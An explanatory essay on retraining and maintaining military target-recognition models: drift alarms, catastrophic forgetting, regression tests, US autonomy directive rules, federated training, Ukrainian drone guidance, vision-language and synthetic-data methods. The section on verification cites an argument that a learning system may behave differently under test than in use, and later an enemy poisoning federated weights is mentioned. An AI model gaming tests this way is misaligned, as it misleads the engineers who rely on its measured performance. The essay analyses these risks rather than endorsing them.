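Correctly labelled pictures can improve a recogniser only after somebody retrains it, checks that it still recognises the old vehicles and installs the new version on the right machines. Systems engineering treats the model, its sensors, the people who use it, their procedures and their surroundings as one system to design and test together. Systems engineers have proposed many ways to keep learned systems current, though much of this work is still argument and simulation.

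### Faults between the parts

The opening chapter of *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's software detected her about six seconds before the impact and determined that braking was needed 1.2 seconds before it. A one-second delay, which engineers had added to prevent hasty braking, used up most of the remaining time. The human operator saw her one second before the impact and braked one second after it. Lawless and colleagues call the car a poor team player because it didn't alert the operator when it detected her. A warning sound at six seconds might have saved her, and adding one would have required no retraining.

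In another chapter, Russell, Jalaian and Moskowitz describe how such faults multiply when engineers build a system from several learned parts. Suppose a retrained recogniser scores every vehicle slightly higher than before but ranks them in the same order. A test of that ranking would show no change, but if another program forwards everything that scores above 0.70, analysts will suddenly receive far more targets. The chapter lists "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge, among the known problems of learned systems.

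Because a learned model gets its rules from data, Russell and colleagues treat the data as a bound on how far anyone can rely on the system. A team could apply this by attaching to each model a record of the seasons, sensors and ranges in its training data, and warning analysts when a picture falls outside them. Russell and colleagues also propose that each part of the system pass on a measure of its uncertainty, and that engineers simulate many combinations of parts before use. They reject the simplest bound, keeping new data away from the system altogether, because it would usually make the system too limited.

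The chapter's one experiment used 29 weekly activity reports by Army information scientists, averaging 195 words each. One program found topics in the reports, and other programs used those topics to judge which reports were alike. The researchers changed only the number of topics, one of the topic program's 15 or so settings. Their rule of thumb allowed 8 to 12 topics. Some reports that looked closely related with 10 topics showed no relation with 12.

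This shows that a reasonable choice in one part of a system can overturn the output of the next, but not how often that would happen in targeting, because the researchers had only 29 short reports and judged the results by reading the reports, without a set of right answers.

Testing every combination of settings is impractical. Three models with seven settings each have 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations between them, even if each setting has just two possible values. Russell and colleagues underestimate this number as at least 15,120, which they calculate as 7! × 3, because 7! is the number of ways to order seven settings rather than to choose their values.

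### Why a passed test expires

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. An engineer tests the system on inputs that resemble real ones and, if the outputs are right, infers that it will behave the same way in use. In a later chapter of the volume, Shadab, Kulkarni and Salado argue that this inference is valid only for systems whose behaviour doesn't change, and that learning undermines it in four ways.

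A system might learn to respond to tests differently from real situations, so that it passes without being able to handle those situations. The risk grows if engineers reuse the same tests for every release. The system might also keep changing after testing, so that the prototypes and simulations engineers examined in its place no longer represent it. If it can learn new tasks, nobody can write a complete list of what to test. Finally, it may learn from the test itself and be slightly different afterward.

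The chapter supports these points by reasoning, not experiment, and most of them concern systems that learn while in use. Engineers can avoid several of the problems by freezing the recogniser's weights. Testing a frozen model doesn't change it, and anyone who keeps a copy of the file can restore it exactly. Retraining in batches produces a series of frozen versions that people can test one at a time, which is a good reason to prefer it to letting each drone learn as it flies.

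The exam problem affects frozen models too, because engineers naturally keep the versions that do well on the test. For one fixed model, Shaya's 3,203 radar images bound the gap between measured and true error at 2.4 percentage points. Now suppose that a team issues a new version every five days, or 73 a year, and wants the bound to hold for all of them:

√[(ln 73 + ln(2/0.05)) / (2 × 3,203)] ≈ 3.5 percentage points

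Even this figure assumes the team chose all 73 versions before seeing any results. In practice, engineers look at each result before they build the next version, so the formula gives no guarantee. The team can reduce this problem by hiding some test pictures from the people who train the model and replacing those pictures regularly.

### Noticing that something has changed

Suppose analysts near the front are using a frozen recogniser when the harvest begins. Combine harvesters, which are not in its training data, fill the roads, and the recogniser labels many of them "launcher".

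Somebody has to decide what to monitor. The share of alerts that analysts reject is a cheap choice because it needs no extra labels. A simple drift test compares today's share, r, with the usual share, r₀, over n alerts:

z = (r − r₀) / √[r₀(1 − r₀) / n]

The denominator is the typical size of day-to-day chance variation. If analysts usually reject 20% of alerts and see 100 a day, that variation is 4 percentage points. An alarm set at z = 2 goes off when they reject more than 28 in a day, which happens by chance on about 2% of ordinary days. If the harvest raises the true rejection rate to 25%, the alarm goes off on about 21% of days, so the team waits about five days on average for the first alarm.

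Setting the alarm at z = 3, or more than 32 rejections, reduces false alarms to about one in 600 days. But the average wait then rises to about 22 days, and the harvest may be over by then.

The calculation treats alerts as independent, but one harvester driving up and down a field can produce ten rejections, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. False alarms also add up across tests. A team that ran the test separately for five vehicle types, three sensors and three ranges would be running 45 tests, and at z = 2 it would get nearly one false alarm a day. Setting them all at z = 3 would reduce this to about one a fortnight.

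A person then has to find out why the alarm went off. Rejections can rise because of harvesters, the drone's move to an emptier road, a dirty lens or a stricter analyst on shift. Only the harvesters clearly call for new training pictures. If nobody investigates, the team may spend two weeks retraining the model to compensate for a dirty lens.

This test also can't detect missed launchers. When crews hide launchers under canvas, the software flags fewer vehicles, but the share of rejections may stay the same or fall. Somebody therefore still has to search a random sample of the video that triggered no alerts. A munition without a radio link sends back no rejection data.

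### From new pictures to a new model

The team must next decide which video to send back from the front. In the Springer volume, Schaefer and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory expected soldiers and machines to produce more data than battlefield networks could carry. They planned methods to select the most informative data, but had not yet shown that these worked. If a team sends back only rejected alerts, it will get plenty of video of harvesters mistaken for launchers, but none of the launchers the system missed. Someone also has to set aside part of the collected video for testing before training begins.

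Labellers then have to identify the harvesters and decide whether they need their own class. If the old model labelled the new pictures instead, retraining on those labels would reinforce the mistake that the update is supposed to fix, because the old model classifies harvesters as launchers.

The engineer who retrains the model has to choose which old pictures to include. Imagine a tiny recogniser that looks for two features, each of which counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

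score = w₁ × (large wheeled vehicle) + w₂ × (cutting bar)

A launcher should score 1 and a harvester 0. Before the update, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, because no training picture contained a cutting bar, so both vehicles score 1. If the engineer now trains only on harvesters, both features are present in every picture, so training lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The harvester now scores 0, but the launcher's score has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

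Weights of 1 and −1 would have given both vehicles the right score. Training never reached those weights because it included no launcher pictures to push the first weight back up. This loss of old skills is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 after training a network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. The second round of training disrupted what the network had learned in the first. Larger networks have millions of weights, but they still use the same weights for many kinds of picture.

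The simplest remedy is to mix old pictures with the new ones, which does produce weights of 1 and −1 in this example. It works only if somebody has kept the old pictures, and the Navy could not have done it with the P-8 recordings it wiped. Engineers can instead freeze most of the network, or add a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

total loss = loss on new pictures + λ × Σ importanceᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

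A large λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. An engineer has to choose λ, and that choice partly determines whether the new version misses more launchers or flags more harvesters.

### Testing, release and going back

A regression test checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The team runs both versions on the old and new test pictures and compares their answers picture by picture, because two versions with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose each version gets 950 of 1,000 old pictures right. The new version may still get 40 wrong that the old one got right, offset by 40 of the old one's mistakes that it corrects. If the 40 new errors are all pictures of launchers in snow, a team that checks only overall accuracy will miss the problem, and the army won't discover it until winter.

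Someone also has to keep the old regression tests up to date. Once the enemy puts rockets on a common civilian truck, a retrained model that has learned to flag the truck would fail an old test that still labels it harmless. Unless someone corrects the label, testing would keep favoring models that treat the truck as harmless.

Someone who didn't train the model should then weigh its new mistakes against the ones it has stopped making and decide whether to release it, because the engineer who spent two weeks on the update wants it to succeed. A cautious team would first run the new version silently beside the old one on the same video and have analysts examine the vehicles that the two versions label differently. It would then give the new version to one unit before the others. During the changeover, somebody has to record which version each drone carries. Drones that were out of contact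 will still have the old one, so two analysts could see different labels on the same vehicle.

Finally, someone needs a saved copy of the old version and the authority to order a return to it. The old version still confuses harvesters with launchers, so going back to it doesn't make the system safe. These familiar errors may be tolerable in software on an analyst's screen, but a munition that attacks whatever it recognises may be better left unused until a sound version exists.

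Engineers can look for such problems in advance with a hazard analysis, which lists how a system could cause harm, how severe and how likely each harm is, and what would prevent it. For the harvest update, one hazard is that the new version gives higher scores than the old one, so more timber lorries pass a munition's 99% threshold. A sensible control is to recalibrate the scores before anyone loads the model. In 2021, a team at the Naval Postgraduate School assessed the safety risks of software aids for air and missile defence in development and use. Such analyses can show where an update needs a check, but they cover only the hazards somebody thought of, and they don't measure how often those hazards lead to accidents.

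### What the American directive requires after a change

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive behind the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires the armed services to test any changes they make to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its initial operational testing. The services must also monitor whether changes in the design or the operating environment call for more testing. The arrival of harvesters could therefore require a new test even if nobody had changed the software. The original 2012 directive called for a regression test after changes to confirm that critical safety features had not degraded.

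A stricter rule applies to autonomous weapons that went through senior review. They must repeat both stages of approval if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The provision doesn't define how much change is substantial. Retraining the same network to ignore harvesters would probably stay within the earlier approval, but adding a new type of target might not.

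If every update needed two senior approvals, a five-day cycle would be impossible. Officials could approve a range of updates in advance, such as any retraining that keeps the same targets and region and passes a specified test. Another option is the waiver for urgent military need, but nearly every update could qualify in a war where conditions change every month.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review unless they are meant to have an autonomous mode, so how an update is treated depends on the weapon's intended use. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. A retrained recogniser on such a drone would need testing but apparently no senior approval. It would need that approval if the drone were meant to attack by itself.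 Software that only advises analysts appears to fall outside both rules.

The 2023 text also requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Scharre (2023) identifies this requirement as new and connects it with the difficulty of understanding deep learning systems. The requirement could be especially useful in retraining, because if a new version stops recognising launchers in snow, a reviewer can ask which pictures the engineers added or removed.

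### How long the model is out of date

Suppose that conditions change every 30 days and that each change makes the current model obsolete. If an update takes 20 days from the change to installation, the model is out of date for:

20 / 30 = two thirds of the time

If conditions change every 30 days and an update takes five days, the model is out of date one sixth of the time. If an update takes 30 days or more, the model is never current, because conditions have changed again by the time the update arrives.

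The model is out of date as soon as conditions change, which may be well before anyone notices. With the more sensitive drift alarm, the team learns of the harvest after about five days. If the update takes five more, the model is out of date for 10 days in 30. With the stricter alarm, the team learns after about 22 days, and the same five-day update leaves the model out of date for 27 days in 30. Choosing the stricter alarm to avoid false alarms can therefore lose the team more time than faster computers could save.

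How much harm an outdated model does also varies. If the error rate is 5% for a current model and 25% for an outdated one, the average is about 18% with 20-day updates and 8% with five-day updates. If the outdated model's error rate is only 6%, the averages are 5.7% and 5.2%, and the risk of releasing a bad update may outweigh the gain.

Faster updates can leave less time for testing. Suppose drones bring back 20 independent, confirmed sightings a day from the new conditions. Supporting a claim of less than 1% error takes about 300 test pictures without a mistake, or 15 days of sightings. Three days of sightings provide only 60 pictures. Even if the model gets all of them right, its true error rate could still be about 5%, and using them all for testing leaves none for training. It would therefore make sense to send quick updates to analysts' screens, where people can reject false alarms,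 and to test models for unsupervised munitions for longer.

An intelligent enemy may develop new tricks in response to the updates themselves, which complicates the calculation. Suppose crews need 10 days after each update to find a way round it. If updates take 20 days, changes still come every 30 days. If updates take five days, changes come every 15 days, and the model is out of date for a third of the time, rather than the sixth expected on a fixed 30-day schedule. Faster updates still help, and they force the crews to invent new disguises twice as often, but the benefit is smaller than the fixed schedule suggests.

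### Updating models in the field

Project Maven provides most of the public evidence on update speed. It reportedly improved within little more than a week in 2017 and was retrained overnight in 2022, which suggests that training itself can be quick. The whole adaptation to Ukraine seems to have taken months, presumably because people also had to find and label pictures, choose among algorithms and fix technical problems.

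The XVIII Airborne Corps tests and adjusts its algorithms every 90 days. If conditions changed every 30 days and the corps made no adjustments between sessions, its models would be up to date at most a third of the time. The corps may well react faster when something urgent happens. For small attack drones, no public figure seems to exist for the time between a missed target and a corrected model on the aircraft.

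Federated training is a proposal for reducing the delay. Each unit trains a copy of the model on its own video and sends only the resulting weights to a central server, which averages them and returns a shared model. In the basic method, units with more pictures count for more:

shared weight = Σ (nₖ / n) × weight from unit k

Here nₖ is the number of pictures at unit k and n is the total. The video stays at the unit, which helps with secrecy, and sending weights may take less bandwidth than sending thousands of hours of footage.

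But the averaging can dilute the most important new information. Suppose three brigades have 6,000, 3,800 and 200 training pictures, and only the third has met a new kind of camouflage. If training raises a weight from 0 to 1 in the third brigade's copy of the model and leaves it at 0 in the others, the shared value is only 0.02, because the third brigade has 2% of the pictures. The shared model can learn more over many rounds, but somebody who knows about the new camouflage may have to give the third brigade a larger share of the average.

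Labeling the pictures is a harder problem. Google has used federated training to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards, where the next word the user types serves as the label. Drone footage of a covered truck comes with no such label, so people at the front would still have to label the pictures or send some of them to experts elsewhere. Central testers would also find it harder to trace an error to its cause, because they couldn't see the pictures behind it. An enemy who captured a unit's equipment might send back harmful weights.

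Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reported that militaries were increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drone operations. This is evidence of interest, but results from front-line tests of federated target recognisers are hard to find, so the method's documented successes are still mainly in civilian products.

### Teams that learn together

Some researchers want people and machines to adapt to each other continuously, with less division between trainers and users. Lawless (2022), in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, argues that machine learning needs stable contexts and that uncertain contexts call for interdependent teams, whose members have different roles and depend on one another's actions. As a simple example, some fighter aircraft can already take control when a hard turn makes the pilot lose consciousness.

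Lawless supports the wider theory with comparisons of countries and oil companies, none of which involved teams that included machines. Among Middle Eastern and North African countries, those with higher scores on the UN's Human Development Index ranked better for patents, with a correlation of −0.81 (negative because the best rank is 1). Freer countries also ranked better, with a correlation of −0.60. A predicted link with population size was not statistically significant. Lawless also notes that Exxon produced about as much oil as Sinopec in 2018 with an eighth of the employees, and takes this as a sign that redundant members harm a team. But richer countries may produce more patents for many reasons, and oil companies differ in much more than redundancy.

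The theory's mathematics has a gap as well. Lawless represents a well-functioning team by a joint entropy no greater than the sum of its members' entropies:

S(A, B) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

Entropy here measures how unpredictable the members' outputs are. In standard information theory, this inequality holds for any two sources, and the left side is smaller whenever knowing one output helps to predict the other. That would be true of an analyst and a recogniser that correct each other's mistakes, but also of a pair that are always fooled by the same canvas. Identifying the better team therefore also requires measuring each team's errors.

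There is better evidence about human teams. The opening chapter of the Springer volume cites a study by Cummings of about 500 scientific teams, in which the best performers were highly interdependent. It is unknown whether this applies to machines. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025) concede in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams* that work on teammates who both talk and physically respond to each other "is not as far along". Their collection includes research by Scheuerman's team on handling data drift with repeated human feedback, which is closer to retraining than patents are.

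Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, turned the idea of mutual learning into a simulation. They track six quantities: the person's expertise and mental workload, the AI's competence and authority, and the pair's trust and shared awareness of the situation. One equation describes how the AI's competence changes:

change in competence = α × human feedback − β × environmental uncertainty

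The second term represents drift. Competence holds steady only if feedback equals β/α times uncertainty, so a situation that becomes twice as uncertain needs twice as much feedback. The equation expresses the case for human trainers, but it assumes feedback always helps. In this equation, a tired analyst who labels harvesters as launchers would raise the AI's competence just as a careful one would.

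Another equation sets how much authority the person hands to the AI:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools applied the model to an hour of planning for a hypothetical cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially changes by +0.18. They intended authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with the starting trust and awareness, even an uncertainty of 1 gives a change of +0.0175. Authority would therefore keep rising until trust or awareness fell.

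In the simulation, expertise and competence both improve for the first 30 minutes. Trust then collapses, the AI quickly loses its authority, and the expected military advantage turns negative. That last result follows partly from the model's assumption that the AI's authority contributes to military advantage. The simulation shows what the equations imply for one set of invented numbers. It involved no soldiers and no trained recogniser, and an army can't use it to work out how much feedback a real system needs.

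Maathuis and Cools also cite an experiment in which structured co-learning in a simulated search-and-rescue task helped participants understand their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. A targeting unit that tries co-learning should therefore count missed launchers and false alarms before and after, because analysts who say they understand the software better may still make as many mistakes with it.

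## Ways to rely less on human trainers

Every round of retraining takes analysts away from other work, and those who know the front best are the hardest to spare. Developers can use less of analysts' time in several ways, the easiest of which is to narrow the software's task.

### Following a target that a person has chosen

In "last-mile" guidance, a pilot flies a drone towards a target and marks it on the video. Software then steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming has cut the radio link. A May 2026 report, cited in Litnarovych's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, puts this stretch at the final several hundred metres.

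The software compares each new video frame with the marked object as it appeared a moment earlier and follows the closest match. A vehicle under branches in the snow may look nothing like any training picture, but it looks much the same as it did a thirtieth of a second ago. The software doesn't have to recognize it as a rocket launcher, so nobody has to label thousands of pictures of launchers in snow. Someone still has to find the vehicle and decide what it is, and developers have to test whether the software stays on it when a similar one drives past.

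According to Trench Art, a site that covers the war, the method spread to Ukrainian short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The best-known hit rates come from a think-tank report that Breaking Defense (2025) summarised. Ukraine had retrained publicly available models on its own combat data, and drones that no longer needed constant manual control hit their targets about 70–80% of the time, up from 10–20%. The article calls this a three- or fourfold gain, which is correct only if the starting rate was close to 20%.

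The starting range is uncertain. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* quotes an unnamed Ukrainian official who said in 2024 that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%. From that baseline, a rise to 70–80% would multiply the hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7. The two baselines may describe different units, months or amounts of jamming.

Figures for newer drones are no more reliable. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones such as the Hornet, which has a range of 30–200 kilometres and homes in on its target semi-autonomously. Analysts assessed those strikes, but calculating a hit rate also requires the number of drones launched. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports a "success rate above 80%" for the Hornet, a figure that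 comes from a Russian Telegram channel. The channel has little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian drone's success, but it probably couldn't have counted the drones that crashed unnoticed.

Pilots disagree as well. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* cites one who told Reuters that without guidance software he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Another, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, called the targeting systems his unit had tested "still raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly with vehicles moving over uneven ground.

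Even if the large gains are real, they are weak evidence of better recognition. Suppose jamming cuts the link on three flights in four, and a pilot who keeps the link hits the target 60% of the time. Without the software, 15% of flights succeed. If the software takes over on the jammed flights and does as well as the pilot, 60% succeed, which is a fourfold gain without any improvement in telling a launcher from a timber lorry.

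Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish two kinds of weapon with "last-mile" autonomy. Some use it as a fallback when the operator loses contact. Others make the final selection themselves, within limits people set beforehand, and these do need a recogniser. One example is South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which can reportedly capture fixed targets without its operator in an emergency, after training on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these frames amount to 9.25 hours of film at cinema speed, or 3.7 hours at 60 frames a second. They ask whether that is enough footage for a missile that will probably kill the people inside its targets.

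The doubt is reasonable, but hours are a poor measure of training data. What matters is how varied the frames were, which can't be judged from the published number. If the developers took the frames from continuous film and each pass over a vehicle lasted 30 seconds, 9.25 hours would contain only about 1,100 passes. If they picked each frame from a different encounter, which would take a huge effort, 800,000 would be more than five times what Project Maven had labelled by the end of 2017. Wood and colleagues themselves think the developers probably chose still frames with care.

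A map can also narrow the recogniser's task. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map drawn by people. A good map can improve a recogniser's results more than a better model can. With the error rates used earlier, 15% of alerts are correct on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, and 82% are correct where one in five is. Someone can get that improvement by drawing a line round the second road, without labelling any pictures. But the line goes out of date when a bus full of evacuees crosses it, and a drone with no radio link can't receive a new one.

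According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian systems typically don't handle the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets. The Ukrainian ministry's more recent account, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), describes somewhat more autonomy. Long-range drones navigate by matching roads and rivers to stored satellite pictures, and in the last phase the software identifies military equipment in the video. The software must be trained to recognize that equipment, so this step again requires human trainers.

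### Describing a target in words

Large vision-language models offer a way to recognise a vehicle without collecting labelled pictures of it. CLIP, the model that TNO tested on military vehicles, has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures makes each picture's list similar to its own caption's and different from the others'. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, set out the loss. For one picture, it is:

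loss = −ln[e^(Iᵢ·Tᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(Iᵢ·Tⱼ/t)]

Iᵢ is the list of numbers for picture i, and Tᵢ is the list for its caption. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and t is a scaling factor. The full version averages this term with the same term with pictures and captions swapped. This is the loss of an ordinary recogniser, with captions in place of classes.

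The software recognises things by comparing a new picture with whatever phrases the user types. Suppose a drone films a combine harvester and each list has only two numbers. The picture's list is (0.8, 0.6), "rocket launcher" is (0.6, 0.8) and "timber lorry" is (1, 0). The picture's products with the two phrases are 0.96 and 0.80, so with t at 0.1 the model gives "rocket launcher" a probability of 83%. An analyst then adds the phrase "combine harvester", whose list is (0.8, 0.6). Its product with the picture is 1.00, and the probabilities become 55% for the harvester, 37% for the launcher and 8% for the lorry.

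Here the analyst fixes in a minute a problem that took days of labelling and retraining in the harvest example. But the probabilities still add up to one across the listed phrases, so somebody had to realise that harvesters were causing the trouble. The fix also depends on the model having learned what harvesters look like from that angle.

Written descriptions may help with vehicles too new to have many captioned pictures. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had one model describe a civilian vehicle in words, searched a database for similar descriptions, and had a language model infer the make and model. Adding a newly released car takes a paragraph of text and no large-scale retraining. The method improved recognition by nearly 20% over CLIP. An army could presumably add a new launcher this way from an intelligence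 report, but the description would have to include features that stay visible if crews cover the launcher with canvas.

These models learn mostly from pictures taken at ground level, while drones and satellites take theirs from above. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, used 3,592 overhead images with 80 kinds of object to test five detectors that accept any phrase. The best, OWLv2, drew 68,466 boxes, of which 21,408 were right, and missed about three quarters of the objects. Grounding DINO found only 218 of 86,558 objects when it had to consider all 80 names at once. When Tsourveloudis gave it only the names of the objects present in each image, about three on average, its combined score for missed objects and false alarms improved fifteenfold, but it still found under 4% of the objects. A drone crew would not have a list of exactly what each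 image contains, but the result suggests that a short, well-chosen list of phrases helps.

By July 2026, those five models were no longer the best available. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3, a newer model from Meta, and it beat OWLv2, Grounding DINO and two other families on both of their overhead test collections. On a collection with 20 kinds of object, SAM 3 reached a mean average precision of 11.7 out of 100 from class names alone. When they drew a box around one correct example in the image instead of giving a name, it scored 67.4.

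The 67.4 is less impressive than that jump makes it look, because the score includes the object that was already boxed and the test covered only classes present in the image. The result still suggests a useful division of work, in which an analyst finds one vehicle in a column and the software finds the rest. This saves a lot of box-drawing but doesn't help the analyst find the first vehicle.

SAM 3 also had trouble recognising some places that armed forces must take particular care to spare. When Dabaja and Celik had it choose among 30 descriptions for each whole overhead scene, it labelled 93% of the car parks correctly but none of the 300 schools. They suspect that the model recognises churches by their steeples and façades, which can't be seen from above, and it may miss schools for the same reason. On the same set of scenes, CLIP labelled 69% correctly overall, compared with 39% for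 SAM 3, and a version of CLIP adapted to overhead pictures reached 95%. The weakness is therefore specific to SAM 3 when used this way, and adapting it may well help it recognise schools. Until somebody has tested that, a list of school coordinates is a better safeguard than prompting the model with the word "school".

Radar images have less in common with anything on the internet. Ramirez and colleagues took a general vision-language model and trained part of it on 3,112 labelled radar images from MSTAR, covering 11 types of target. They changed the labels to Wikipedia's spellings, such as "BMP-2" for "BMP2", to draw on any relevant text in the model's earlier training. The model reached 98% accuracy. But Shaya got 99.1% on a similar MSTAR test with a conventional network and about as many images, so the general model's earlier training doesn't seem to have reduced the number of labels needed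 here. Unlike the conventional network, though, the general model can describe a target in a sentence.

Ramirez and colleagues warn that their images of three target types came from a site in Alabama and those of the other eight from one in Florida, so a model could use the ground to tell which group a target belonged to. That clue alone can't explain the result, because a model that recognised only the site and then guessed would be right about 18% of the time, compared with 9% for pure guessing. The more serious limit is that MSTAR is a poor guide to performance over new ground.

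### Making the training pictures

Software can also produce pictures that nobody has managed to take. In the older method, a program places a 3D model of a vehicle in a scene and renders it from many angles. The program sets the vehicle's position, so nobody has to draw the box or add the label by hand. Newer image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture matches a written description.

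In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO measured how much generated pictures improve a detector when real photographs are scarce. They used eight real photographs of each of 15 military vehicles to adjust a separate copy of an image generator for each vehicle. Each copy then made 150 new pictures from descriptions written by a language model. A detector trained on both the real and generated pictures scored up to 8.0 points higher in mean average precision than one trained only on the real ones. Using outlines from 3D models to control the vehicle's pose added another 4.1 points. With 24 real photographs per vehicle, the outlines brought no further benefit.

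The eight photographs still mattered a great deal. The researchers balanced the two sources during training, so each real photograph appeared roughly 19 times as often as each generated one. The generator presumably learned from its earlier training what mud, fog and evening light look like, so it can put a Leopard tank in all of them. But it has no such information about a hatch that appears in none of the eight photographs, and may generate a made-up one.

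Training the detector took 120 real photographs, eight of each of 15 vehicles, but checking it took another 599. The researchers used 150 of those to choose the best version of the detector and 449 to test it. Generated pictures can't simply replace the 599 photographs used for checking, because a detector that does well on generated pictures may only have learned patterns specific to the generator.

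Engineers call the drop in performance from artificial to real scenes the simulation-reality gap. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) attributes the size of the gap mainly to how good and how representative the artificial and real data are. The usual remedies are to mix real pictures into the training data or to train on them afterwards, so people still have to supply some. The paper also claims that automatic labels avoid the biases of human ones. This is true of the boxes that mark objects in each picture, but people still choose the scenes, and their choices can bias the data.

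*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) shows how such a choice enters the data. It describes collecting 2,000 background photographs from the web and keeping 1,751 for artificial thermal scenes. One selection rule was to prefer photographs with few people, on the grounds that civilians are sparse in a war zone. That may be harmless when the software is looking for a drone in the sky. If a team applied the same rule to a recogniser of ground vehicles, the training data would include few crowded scenes, such as market days, even if every label were correct.

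As with TNO's edited camouflage, artificial pictures help most when somebody already knows what is missing and can describe it to the generator.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning removes the labels altogether. A program tries actions in a simulation, receives a reward when things go well, and gradually prefers the actions that earned more. One common version keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring and corrects it after every attempt:

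new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best later estimate − old estimate)

Here α sets how far one attempt moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a program is learning where a surveillance drone should look, with a reward of 1 for finding a launcher. Its estimate for searching woods is 0.2. It searches a wood and finds a launcher, and the exercise ends, so there are no later rewards to add. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28.

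After thousands of simulated searches, the estimate settles near the share that succeed, which is about 0.8 if the simulation's designers hid launchers in the woods 80% of the time. If the real enemy has moved its launchers into barns and uses the woods only 10% of the time, the drone will keep searching the woods. It learned to do so from the designers' choices, and again nobody mislabelled anything.

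The method works extremely well when the simulation is accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026) cite programs that beat 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players and surpassed people at chess and Go. A program that plays a game practises in the same world it will later compete in. Air combat is closer to this than most warfare, because engineers can simulate how an aircraft turns. Wood and colleagues describe a test in which Centaur, a system from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen fighter against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise. Helsing says Centaur can gain "decades of virtual air combat experience" in 24 hours.

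Military uses other than flying are at an earlier stage. Schadd and colleagues reviewed 20 applications from peer-reviewed work on reinforcement learning that helps people make defence decisions. The applications cover planning, preparing, moving and employing forces. They come from only eight countries, including Germany, France and Britain, and the review leaves out American and Chinese research. It concerns choosing actions under uncertainty, which is a different task from recognising a vehicle in a picture. A better search plan can bring a drone over the right barn, but a recogniser still has to identify what is in the camera's images.

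Schadd and colleagues also stress that commanders see only part of the situation, and that some of their information is late or planted. A simulation can include false reports, as long as its designers can guess how the enemy will lie.

### Models that label their own pictures

A model can also label its own training pictures. It keeps the labels it is most confident about and trains on them as though a person had supplied them. OWLv2 learned partly in this way, from boxes that software had drawn on a huge collection of captioned web pictures. In Tsourveloudis's test, OWLv2 found more than three times as many objects as any other model tested, so self-labelling can work.

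Fokkinga and colleagues used the idea to label their generated images of vehicles. Grounding DINO drew the boxes from the phrase "military vehicle" alone, and the researchers checked by eye that the boxes fitted well. The type of vehicle, which is the hard part of the label, was known from which version of the generator had made the picture. The method probably worked because the software only had to locate the vehicle, while the type came from a source that wasn't subject to the software's errors.

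Training can reinforce a model's errors when the model supplies the whole label. For example, the model classifies the canvas-covered launcher as a civilian lorry with a probability of 0.98. A person's correct label would push the "lorry" score down hard. With the model's own label, the slope is −0.02, so training pushes the score up slightly. One such picture has almost no effect, but ten thousand make the model more confident in its error, while its measured accuracy on its own labels stays at 100%. Keeping only high-confidence labels doesn't help, because this wrong label already has a probability of 0.98.

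Self-labelling is safer if the label comes from a better view of the same object. A drone may film a vehicle from two kilometres and then from two hundred metres. If the close view is clear, the software can apply the label from that view to the distant frames and learn what the vehicle looks like from far away, without anyone labelling the frames by hand. This method works well for range, haze and blur, but not for a launcher under canvas, which stays hidden at both distances. People would still have to check a random sample of the labels, including those the software is confident about.

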